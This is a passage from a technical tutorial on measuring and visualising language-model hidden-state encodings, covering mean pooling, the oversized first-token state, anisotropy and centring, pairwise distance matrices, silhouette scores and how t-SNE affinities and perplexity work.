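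Averaging only over the question removes c from the encoding and solves both problems. The derivation does not apply to shared text at the end of a prompt, such as "Give only the final answer", because the hidden states there can depend on the question and so differ between prompts. These states may contain useful information, but the researcher should decide in advance whether to include them. The average should never include padding, the filler tokens that software adds to make prompts in a batch equally long.

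### The unusually large first hidden state

A single token can distort the average. Ning and colleagues measured the length (norm) of hidden states in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B while the models processed passages from books. In the middle layers of both models, the state at the first position was far larger than the others. The great majority of tokens in LLaMa's vocabulary had very large states when Ning and colleagues put them first, so the special marker that normally starts LLaMa's inputs is not the cause.

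Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same effect for over 98% of the vocabulary in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention component applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This turns the token's vector towards a direction that a multilayer perceptron in an early layer amplifies, producing enormous values in a few coordinates. Each component adds its output to a running total, so these values persist until a late layer adds nearly opposite ones. In Llama 2 7B they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the thirty-first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the amplified state can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the states of other tokens.

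How much the first token's state shifts a mean-pooled encoding depends on the number of tokens. A first state with a norm of 500 adds a vector of length 5 to the average of 100 tokens, but only about 0.3 to the average of 1,600. These two encodings would be about 4.7 units apart in that direction even if the prompts had the same meaning. The gap is smaller but still present when the prompts are fairly similar in length, since the same state adds 8.3 at 60 tokens and 6.3 at 80.

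Sun and colleagues found that the amplified states point in almost the same direction regardless of the token, so the first state acts like a one-token shared prefix with a very large c. Cosine distance ignores the magnitude of a single hidden state, but using it after averaging doesn't remove this effect, because the first state has already changed the direction of the average.

When mean pooling at a middle layer, the researcher should plot the norm at each position for a few prompts and drop the first token if its norm stands out. Ning and colleagues often did this for their plots. Averaging only over the question also leaves out the first token, if something comes before the question. Last-token pooling leaves it out unless the prompt is a single token.

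Dropping the first token is not always enough. Sun and colleagues report that full stops and newlines can have similarly large states, which matters if one template has more line breaks than another. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 before averaging limits the influence of any single token, but it also discards real differences in size. Some models don't have the problem. In 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, an extra normalisation step reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and certain kinds of gate on the attention output effectively eliminated the large values.

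### Why averaging makes groups look tight

Suppose a prompt's hidden states scatter around a centre m<sub>i</sub>, at an average squared distance V, and that each token's deviation is independent of the others. The deviations partly cancel when averaged, so the expected squared distance between the encoding and m<sub>i</sub> is V/T. For two prompts of T tokens, the expected squared distance between encodings is

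|m<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>j</sub>|² + 2V/T

The table shows the result for V = 400 when all prompts in a category have the same centre and the centres of two categories are 2 units apart.

| Tokens averaged | Squared distance, same category | Squared distance, different categories | Ratio of typical distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 804 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | 1.22 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

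The individual hidden states are equally mixed in all three rows, yet the encodings go from no visible grouping to two well-separated clusters. The clusters reflect a real difference between the category averages, but they don't show that the model separates the categories in its individual hidden states, which are what its later layers receive.

Real tokens are not independent, so the tightening eventually levels off. If the deviations within a prompt have a correlation of 0.05, then by the formula for paraphrase families, 100 tokens are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and 1,600 to about 20. At shorter lengths, a category with longer prompts can still look tighter than the rest. Averaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens from every prompt shows how much of the difference is due to length.

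Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a related result for vectors of length 1. Averaging each vector with k others from the same set lowers the average distance between the vectors, and a larger k lowers it further. When they measure distance with a plain inner product, their formula implies that the average distance falls by less than 1% for a set of 100 vectors. Cosine distance falls faster because averaging also shortens the vectors. In their experiments on real text, how concentrated the vectors were depended more on how much the meaning varied within a text than on how long the text was.

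Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different sizes. With mean-pooled encodings from DeBERTa-v3, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, which reduces the cosine distance to a third. Similarity rose partly because averaging cancelled variation and partly because longer comments lay closer to a direction common to all the encodings. DeBERTa is not a causal model, and one of the other two models tested, which was trained on sentence similarity, showed almost no trend, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each model.

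Liu and Shu also ran what they call a length-only placebo. They replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, regardless of topic, author or date, and repeated the analysis. The placebo reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forums. To run the same check on a category plot, the researcher can replace every prompt with unrelated text of the same token length and redraw the plot with the original colours. Any groups that remain are due to length.

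### What the average loses

An average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors in it, so at the input layer "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same mean-pooled encoding if they split into the same tokens. This is true even in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position, because both sentences use the same five positions. The encodings can differ at later layers, where attention has mixed information about earlier tokens into each token's state.

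Averaging over positions also removes position as a separate source of structure. Ning and colleagues found that GPT-2's states trace a winding curve as position increases, and they sometimes averaged over positions to remove that pattern. In GPT-2's input layer, the result still includes the average of the position vectors, which is the same for all prompts of equal length and changes with length.

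An average also discards how the states are spread around their centre. If half of one prompt's states lie at +5 and half at −5 along one direction, and another prompt's do the same along a different direction, both encodings are zero. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with the score (1 − d<sub>μ</sub>)d<sub>Σ</sub>, where d<sub>μ</sub> is the distance between two texts' averages and d<sub>Σ</sub> is the distance between their spreads, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is high when the averages are similar but the spreads differ.

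Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean score was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE, a version of BERT trained further to produce text encodings. Good results from dedicated encoding models are therefore weak evidence that mean pooling preserves as much information in an ordinary language model. If two categories overlap after mean pooling, the researcher can't conclude that the model represents them the same way.

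Averaging may preserve information from a few tokens but make it too weak to notice. If a single token identifies the category, its vector has a weight of only 1/100 in the average for a 100-token prompt, although the vectors of later tokens may also carry its influence. Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, is more sensitive to such tokens but also to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that last-token pooling was best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling was best for social and governance content.

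### Choosing a layer

A researcher with a 32-layer model can make at least 32 maps and show the one with the clearest groups. Suppose each map has a 5% chance of looking convincingly grouped when there is no category structure. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one map would look convincing is 1 − 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or 81%. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. Trying several pooling rules at each layer raises the chance further.

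*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this selection effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the best layer on the test data raised the reported score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case, compared with choosing it on separate validation data. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output when chosen on the test data but did worse than the output when chosen on the validation data.

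Earlier work gives some reasons to prefer certain layers in advance. Wang and colleagues found that intermediate layers often do better than the final one on prompts, but that late layers did well on generated text. Averaging over all layers did about as well as the best single layer in their tests, so it is a reasonable option for someone who doesn't want to choose. The "final layer" also needs a precise definition, because a normalisation step follows the last block. Ning and colleagues saw norms rise sharply in that block and drop after the normalisation.

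Raw distances can't be compared directly across layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to a token's input vector and tracked the resulting differences through a small reasoning model. The differences grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. A larger gap between categories at layer 15 than at layer 2 may therefore mean only that all differences are larger at layer 15. Dividing the average distance between categories by the average distance within them gives a fairer comparison.

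It is safest to fix the layer before looking at the test prompts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested all 32 layers on training data and took the earliest one with the highest score, so the evaluation data could not influence the choice. Agarwal chose among three candidate layers using mean pooling, to avoid favouring whichever pooling rule later performed best. The ranking of results hardly changed at the other two layers, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

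If the researcher has only one set of prompts, the test has to account for picking the highest-scoring layer. One method is to shuffle the category labels, calculate the separation score at every layer and keep the highest, then repeat this many times. The researcher should compare the best real score with these highest shuffled scores, not with shuffled scores from the best real layer alone. Whichever method the researcher uses, the paper should plot the score for every layer alongside the untrained model's scores, and show maps from several evenly spaced layers.

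## Computing and reading the pairwise distance matrix

A pairwise distance matrix contains the distance between every pair of encodings, but most readers see only its colours. These depend on the distance measure, the order of the rows and the range of the colour scale, so the same encodings can produce an almost uniform square or four distinct blocks.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

For two encodings x and y with d coordinates, the Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

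|x − y| = √((x<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (x<sub>d</sub> − y<sub>d</sub>)²)

The cosine distance depends only on their directions:

1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + … + x<sub>d</sub>y<sub>d</sub>, and |x| is the length of x. The cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance but have a cosine distance of 0. If every encoding has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank the pairs in the same order; otherwise the orders can differ.

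A matrix for 120 prompts has 14,400 cells. The 120 cells on the diagonal are zero because each holds the distance from an encoding to itself. Each remaining distance appears twice, which leaves 7,140 distinct pairs.

### How sorting makes blocks

Shaded matrices are older than computers. *The History of the Cluster Heat Map* (Wilkinson and Friendly, 2009) reproduces a table of Paris districts that Loua coloured by hand in 1873 and a 1909 matrix that the anthropologist Jan Czekanowski sorted so that groups appeared as blocks along the diagonal.

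Sorting a distance matrix by category makes small differences easier to see without changing any distances. Suppose that same-category and mixed-category distances are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that same-category distances are 0.5 smaller on average. A random same-category pair is then closer than a random mixed pair only 64% of the time. With the prompts in random order, the matrix looks like speckle. Once the researcher sorts the rows and columns, each category of 30 prompts fills a square of 900 adjacent cells. Viewers average over those cells, so a small but real difference in average distance looks like a solid block, even though the block is a poor guide to the distance between any one pair.

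Sorting by another label can expose a confound, as with the templates in the crossed design. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* shows genome samples sorted by processing date, and a band of high values on certain dates reveals a batch effect.

Some software sorts the rows with a clustering algorithm instead. *A tutorial in displaying mass spectrometry-based proteomic data using heat maps* (Key, 2012) describes the usual method, which starts with each item as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. The merges form a tree, and the rows follow the order of its branches. Columbia Public Health's *Heat Maps and Quilt Plots* warns that this method imposes a tree structure on the data whether or not the data has one. Even random vectors will show some darker patches along the diagonal, because the algorithm places the closest ones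 next to each other.

The clustering tree doesn't fix the order of the rows. The two branches at each merge can go in either order, so a tree with n items allows 2<sup>n−1</sup> row orders. *Unboxing cluster heatmaps* notes that swapping branches leaves the data and the tree unchanged but strongly affects which clusters people see. *NeatMap* points out that adjacent rows aren't necessarily close in distance. A clustered order is still useful for checking whether items in the same category end up near each other, since the algorithm never received the categories, but the blocks themselves are not evidence of groups.

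### How the colour scale exaggerates

Suppose same-category pairs have an average cosine distance of 0.010 and mixed pairs 0.012. The plotting library seaborn takes the limits of its colour scale from the data unless the user sets them. If the distances run from 0.008 to 0.014, the two averages fall a third and two-thirds of the way along the scale, and the blocks will be obvious. The zeros on the diagonal would normally set the lower limit to 0 and reduce the contrast. But researchers often blank out the diagonal, and seaborn's "robust" option, which takes the limits from quantiles, may also exclude the zeros because they make up less than 1% of the cells in a 120-prompt matrix.

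Colour scales based on percentiles give each colour about the same number of cells, so the picture always uses the full range of colours, however small the differences are. For data with outliers, Key recommends a compromise, using one or two colours for the extreme values and equal steps for the rest. This helps make patterns visible, but a plot used to claim category structure also has to show how large the differences are.

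A safer colour scale starts at zero, has an upper limit chosen in advance, and stays the same for every layer, model and baseline. The average distance between unrelated prompts, measured on a separate set, is a sensible guide for the upper limit. The figure should also include a colour key. If the blocks disappear on this scale, the difference between within-category and between-category distances is small compared with the distances, though it may still be consistent.

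Histograms of same-category and mixed-pair distances, plotted on one axis, show how consistently the two groups differ. Each histogram is scaled to the same area because the groups differ in size. The crossed design with 120 prompts has 1,740 same-category pairs and 5,400 mixed ones. The 120 pairs that share a problem need their own histogram, since they would otherwise make the categories look tighter. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) includes a similar plot, which separates pairs of vectors from the same recording from pairs from different recordings. Each prompt appears in 119 pairs, so the distances are not independent, and an ordinary significance test on them would overstate the evidence.

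### The common mean

Cosine distances between encodings are often tiny even when the prompts have nothing in common. Suppose every encoding is the sum of a shared vector m with length 10 and an individual part with length 1, and that all these vectors are at right angles to each other. For any two encodings, x · y is 100 and each length is √101. The cosine distance is

1 − 100/101 ≈ 0.01

The individual parts are unrelated, yet the prompts would look nearly identical in a matrix plotted on a scale from 0 to 1. Centring, which subtracts the common mean from every encoding, removes m. The cosine distance then rises to about 1 (1.008 for 120 prompts, because the common mean also contains a little of each individual part). The Euclidean distance is √2 before and after centring, because subtracting the same vector from two points doesn't change the distance between them.

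If the part shared by all encodings has length M and the individual parts have length R, the cosine distance between unrelated encodings is R²/(M² + R²). *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two quick checks for a large shared part, the average cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs of mean-pooled encodings and the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the average encoding divided by the average length of the encodings. This ratio is near 0 when the encodings point in all directions and near 1 when one direction dominates.

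The two checks are closely related because, if all encodings have the same length, the average cosine similarity is roughly the square of the mean-norm ratio. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, a set of 169 last-token encodings had a ratio of 0.950, which implies a typical cosine distance of 1 − 0.950², or about 0.10. The measured median distance was also 0.10.

### The narrow cone

This tendency of a model's vectors to crowd around one direction, as if they lay in a narrow cone, is called anisotropy. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), Jun Gao and colleagues first described it in 2019 while studying the embeddings that a model stores for its vocabulary. Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that embeddings spread almost evenly around their own centre, so the cone comes mainly from a common shift away from the origin. In 2025 Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk traced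 the shift to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a model's weights in training. That explanation concerns stored embeddings and may not apply to the hidden states of middle layers.

Kawin Ethayarajh reported the same crowding in the hidden states of BERT and GPT-2 in 2019. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel examined which coordinates were responsible. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>/(|x||y|), so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average similarity.

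A coordinate with a large constant value raises every similarity equally, so it doesn't affect which pairs are closest. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also recalculated the similarities without the dominant coordinates. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities recalculated without one coordinate explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones, so the ranking of pairs had depended almost entirely on that coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. But setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Many of these coordinates responded to full stops or to the first position in the text, much like the very large hidden states that distort mean pooling.

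Newer models show the same crowding. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models and found average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer they examined. In OPT-6.7B, reaching 98% took 3,477 directions, although the average similarity was also 0.99. A large common mean and a few dominant directions are separate problems, so researchers need to check for both. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a non-Transformer language model.

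The size of the common mean depends on the layer. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the length of the average vector in GPT-2 grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The distance from this vector to the centroids of individual tokens is about 0.8 times its length in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times in the last. By the formula above, unrelated vectors would have a cosine distance of about 0.39 in the middle layers and 0.08 in the last. A researcher who compared raw cosine matrices could conclude that the model merges its categories in the last layer, when only the common mean has grown.

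A model with crowded encodings can still work well. In Holmström and colleagues' study, the two model families that best transferred skills from English to other languages were also the most anisotropic. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that anisotropy may reflect a useful reduction in the number of dimensions.

### What centring and standardising change

Centring can show that a high similarity came mostly from the common mean. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centroids in Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), it reduced the similarity between centroids one time step apart from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Centring may do little to change which points are neighbours. Holmström and colleagues calculated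 a score from 0 to 1 based on each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine distance, and centring changed it by only 0.003 on average.

Centring can create patterns in the distance matrix because the common mean is computed from the prompts in the study. With two equally large categories, centring makes the centroids exact opposites, at a cosine distance of 2, if they differ at all. This happens even with a random split of unrelated prompts. With four equally large categories whose centroids are equally far from the common mean, the average cosine distance between centroids is always 1.33. A matrix of centred category centroids can therefore look like strong evidence of opposition between categories even when the labels are arbitrary.

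Unequal category sizes cause a different distortion. Suppose a study has 90 algebra prompts and 30 geometry prompts, the two category centroids are 2 units apart, and each prompt also has its own component of length 1 at right angles to everything else. The overall mean lies three-quarters of the way from the geometry centroid to the algebra centroid. After centring, the cosine distance is about 0.80 between two algebra prompts and about 0.31 between two geometry prompts. Geometry looks much tighter only because it has fewer prompts. Using equal numbers of prompts avoids this problem, as does subtracting the mean of a separate reference set.

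*Readable, Faithful, Used* checks how well distances between encodings of demographic groups match survey data. At layer 17, centring the encodings raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, for instance from 0.455 to 0.375. The study kept the uncentred encodings because its conclusions depended on comparisons within types.

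Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the encodings, so no coordinate dominates because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardised vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better in nearly every layer of the models they tested. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates had large standard deviations as well as large averages. Standardising can change similarity rankings substantially. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarities in Llama 2 before and after standardising and found rank correlations of about 0.96 for some sets of sentences and 0.65 for another.

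However, standardising can shrink the difference the researcher is looking for. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 within each category, and one coordinate averages 0 for category A and 6 for category B. That difference in averages raises the coordinate's overall standard deviation to √10, or 3.16, so standardising divides its squared differences by 10 and leaves the other 999 coordinates unchanged. The gap between typical same-category and mixed distances falls from 0.40 to 0.04. The researcher should show the raw, centred and standardised results and say in advance which one the conclusion will be based on.

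### Why all the distances look alike

Distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal. If the coordinates of two vectors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the squared difference at each coordinate has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. For 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance has a mean of 8,192 and a standard deviation of √32,768, or about 181. The distance itself has a mean of about 90.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. Almost all of the 7,140 distances between 120 such vectors would lie between 87 and 94. In two dimensions, the mean distance is about 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.9.

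This narrowing is called concentration of distances. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how it weakens the distinction between a point's nearest and farthest neighbours. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) adds that a little noise can then change which points are nearest. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, although it is not especially close to any of them. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a point exactly at the centre would be 64 from every other point instead of 90.5. In a distance matrix, a prompt with such an encoding appears as a stripe running the full width and height, and the prompt is worth checking for an odd length or format.

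Real encodings are less extreme because their coordinates are not independent. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) estimates that the input embeddings around one GPT-2 token spread out in only about 53 dimensions. With 53 independent coordinates, a typical distance is about 10.3 and the standard deviation is still about 1, so distances vary by about 10% instead of 1%. Encodings of whole prompts may have a different effective dimension, which the researcher can judge from the spread of the distances.

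Two categories can be well separated even when the relative difference in pairwise distances is small, as in the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and centroids 10 units apart, the typical distance between prompts from different categories rises only from 90.5 to 91.1, or 0.6%, yet a cut halfway between the centroids would misclassify fewer than one prompt in a million.

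Most of the 90.5 units come from differences between individual prompts that have nothing to do with category. Squaring the distances makes it possible to subtract this contribution. If each category has equal weight, the average squared distance between two categories minus the average squared distance within them equals the squared distance between their centroids, apart from sampling error. Here that is 8,292 − 8,192 = 100, so the centroids are 10 units apart.

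### The silhouette score

The silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced, summarises a distance matrix and a set of labels in one number. For encoding i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own category, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other category. The score is

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Each encoding's score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means the encoding is closer on average to its own category, and a negative score means it is closer to another one. The score for the whole set is the average over all encodings.

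Suppose there are two algebra prompts at positions 0 and 2 on a line, and two geometry prompts at 5 and 9.

| Prompt | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra at 0 | 2 | (5 + 9)/2 = 7 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Algebra at 2 | 2 | (3 + 7)/2 = 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Geometry at 5 | 4 | (5 + 3)/2 = 4 | 0 |
| Geometry at 9 | 4 | (9 + 7)/2 = 8 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

The average is 0.45. The geometry prompt at 5 scores 0 because it is as close to the algebra prompts as to the other geometry prompt.

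The score is a ratio, so multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves it unchanged, and a large common mean that shrinks all cosine distances a hundredfold has little effect on it. Concentration pushes the score toward zero, because differences between individual prompts add to both a and b. For the two categories with centroids 10 units apart, the score is about (91.1 − 90.5)/91.1, or 0.006, even though a simple cut separates them almost perfectly. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence against a category difference, and it has to be compared with the scores for shuffled labels rather than with a fixed threshold.

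The choice of categories also affects the score. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) points out that b uses only the nearest other category. If algebra and number theory are close together, each lowers the other's score, and geometry looks unusually distinct. The manual's solution is to calculate a separate score for each pair of categories, using the full encodings rather than a two-dimensional projection. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) notes that a genuine group can also get a low or negative score if it is small and beside a much larger one, or if its shape is long or curved.

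### The matrix compared with a t-SNE map

The main advantage of a distance matrix is that it shows how large a separation is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, started with genetic measurements of 2,638 cells and built a second dataset that kept the order of the pairwise distances but made the distances much more similar. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were hard to tell apart, while the distance matrices clearly showed that the second dataset had weaker clusters. This comparison depends on a shared colour scale, because the two matrices would look much the same if the researcher fitted the colours to each matrix's own range.

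A matrix also shows which categories are close to each other and how spread out each one is, since a loose category has a paler square on the diagonal than a tight one. A t-SNE map can lose both kinds of information.

Differences confined to low-variance directions are easy to miss in a distance matrix. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a hidden state came from. In layers where a few directions held 98% of the variance, probes restricted to those directions did no better than chance, while probes on the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time. The remaining directions contribute only about 2% of the average squared Euclidean distance, so a matrix of those distances would show little of the difference between languages.

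The colours also don't show which directions separate the prompts. The distances do contain that information, because a full set of Euclidean distances determines the arrangement of the points, apart from its position and orientation. Classical multidimensional scaling recovers this arrangement, and de Bodt and colleagues note that the result is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Large distances are easier to judge in a plot of the first two directions than in a t-SNE map, but the plot omits every later direction, including any that separate the categories.

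## Running t-SNE: the algorithm, perplexity and other settings

The t-SNE algorithm computes one table of weights from the distances between encodings and another from the positions of points on the map, then moves the points to make the second table match the first as closely as it can. Perplexity affects the first table, so changing it changes which maps count as good. Most of the other settings affect only the search for a good map.

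### From distances to affinities

In the algorithm that van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, each encoding x<sub>i</sub> divides a total weight of 1 among all the other encodings. The share that goes to x<sub>j</sub> is its affinity:

p<sub>j|i</sub> = exp(−|x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>|² / 2σ<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ<sub>k≠i</sub> exp(−|x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>k</sub>|² / 2σ<sub>i</sub>²)

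This is a bell curve centred on x<sub>i</sub>, and the width σ<sub>i</sub> determines how quickly the affinity falls with distance. The user doesn't choose the widths. The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm finds the width for each point that produces it. The perplexity of a point's affinities is 2<sup>H</sup>, where

H = −Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j|i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>j|i</sub>

If a point divides its weight evenly among k others, its perplexity is k. With uneven weights, perplexity is a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. It rises steadily with the width of the point's curve, so the algorithm can try a width, check whether the perplexity is too high or too low, and keep halving the range that contains the right width. Points in crowded regions end up with narrow curves and isolated points with wide ones.

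To see how much depends on this setting, suppose three algebra prompts lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and three geometry prompts lie at 5, 6 and 7. The table gives the affinities of the algebra prompt at 0.

| Other prompt | Squared distance | Affinity at perplexity 2 (σ = 1.61) | Affinity at perplexity 4 (σ = 3.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra at 1 | 1 | 0.636 | 0.378 |
| Algebra at 2 | 4 | 0.357 | 0.335 |
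| Geometry at 5 | 25 | 0.006 | 0.142 |
| Geometry at 6 | 36 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| Geometry at 7 | 49 | 0.0001 | 0.054 |

At perplexity 2, t-SNE puts 99% of the prompt's weight on the other two algebra prompts. At perplexity 4, it puts 29% on geometry prompts, although the encodings are the same. The prompt has only two neighbours in its own category, so t-SNE has to widen the curve to include geometry prompts and reach an effective four neighbours.

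Affinities are not symmetric, because each point has its own width. The algorithm therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of points n, so that the whole table adds up to 1:

p<sub>ij</sub> = (p<sub>j|i</sub> + p<sub>i|j</sub>) / 2n

The algebra prompt at 1 is halfway between its two neighbours and gives each 0.5, so the weight for the pair at 0 and 1 is (0.636 + 0.5)/12, or about 0.095. Averaging also makes every point's weights add up to more than 1/(2n), so even a prompt far from all the others has neighbours that pull it towards them on the map.

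Multiplying all distances by the same factor does not change the affinities, because the widths scale by that factor too. The shrinking caused by a shared prefix therefore does not change a map of equally long prompts. Adding the same constant to every squared distance also leaves the affinities unchanged, as Bergam and colleagues point out, because the constant cancels in the fraction. They used this to make two datasets with very different distance matrices but nearly identical maps.

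### From affinities to positions

The second table uses the map positions y<sub>i</sub> and a curve that falls much more slowly than a bell curve:

q<sub>ij</sub> = (1 + |y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>|²)<sup>−1</sup> / Σ<sub>k≠l</sub> (1 + |y<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>l</sub>|²)<sup>−1</sup>

This is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the "t" in t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for high-dimensional data. Eleven points can all be the same distance apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. An earlier version of the algorithm used bell curves for both tables. In that version, points at moderate distances had to be placed too far out on the map, and the many weak pulls on them drew everything together in the middle.

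Because the t curve falls more slowly, moderately distant points can sit far apart on the map with little penalty. A pair's weight falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 2.1 on the bell curve exp(−d²), and at 9.9 on the t curve. The white gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map come partly from this stretching, so their width is a poor guide to how empty the space between groups of encodings is.

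The mismatch between the tables is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> log(p<sub>ij</sub> / q<sub>ij</sub>)

The loss penalises two kinds of error very differently. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.001, close neighbours have ended up far apart, and the pair adds 0.023 to the loss. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, distant points have ended up close together, and the pair's own term is −0.002. This second error still raises the loss indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and extra weight on one pair leaves less for the others, but the increase is small. The algorithm therefore prioritises keeping close neighbours together over preserving large distances.

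To reduce the loss, the algorithm repeatedly moves every point a short way against the gradient:

∂C/∂y<sub>i</sub> = 4 Σ<sub>j</sub> (p<sub>ij</sub> − q<sub>ij</sub>)(y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>) / (1 + |y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>|²)

Li and Mossel (2026) explain in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that this splits into two sums. The terms with p<sub>ij</sub> pull point i towards points with which it has a high affinity. The terms with q<sub>ij</sub> push it away from every point, regardless of the encodings, and most strongly from those nearby on the map. Repulsion fades much faster with distance than attraction does. When a pair moves from 1 unit apart to 10, the attraction drops to about a fifth and the repulsion to about 1/250 (if the sum in the denominator of q stays the same). Two halves of a group that land in different parts of the map can therefore still pull each other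 back together, though other points in the way can prevent this.

### Early exaggeration

For the first part of a run, the algorithm multiplies every p<sub>ij</sub> by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 4 for the first 50 steps. The documentation for scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used Python version, gives a default of 12 for the first 250. With a factor of 12, the multiplied p values add up to 12 while the q values still add up to 1, so the q values match them best by being large for the strongest pairs. Neighbours contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, and the clumps can then move past each other into a better arrangement.

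The multiplier then returns to 1. Li and Mossel note that early exaggeration changes which solution the algorithm reaches and how quickly, but not the loss it finally minimises. In their tests, the maps at the end of the exaggerated phase looked significantly different from the finished maps and had tighter clusters. A run that stops soon after this phase can therefore make groups look tighter than they should.

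Some software also allows exaggeration throughout the run. The *Parameter guide* for openTSNE, another Python package, recommends this to make clusters denser and more visibly separate. That may help with a map of a million cells, but it alters the balance of forces in the finished map. In a figure meant to show that categories separate, it adds separation that does not come from the encodings.

### Why perplexity depends on category size

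Suppose a study has six categories of 20 prompts each. Each prompt has 19 neighbours in its own category, so its perplexity can be at most 19 if all its weight stays within that category. At the common default of 30, the algorithm must widen every curve until it gives weight to prompts in other categories, however far away they are.

The smallest possible share of weight outside the category, f, comes from dividing the weight evenly among the 19 prompts inside and evenly among the 100 outside. It solves

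h(f) + (1 − f) log<sub>2</sub> 19 + f log<sub>2</sub> 100 = log<sub>2</sub> 30

where h(f) = −f log<sub>2</sub> f − (1 − f) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − f). The answer is about 9%. At perplexity 60 it is 32%, and at any perplexity up to 19 it is zero. Real encodings have uneven distances, so the actual shares are higher.

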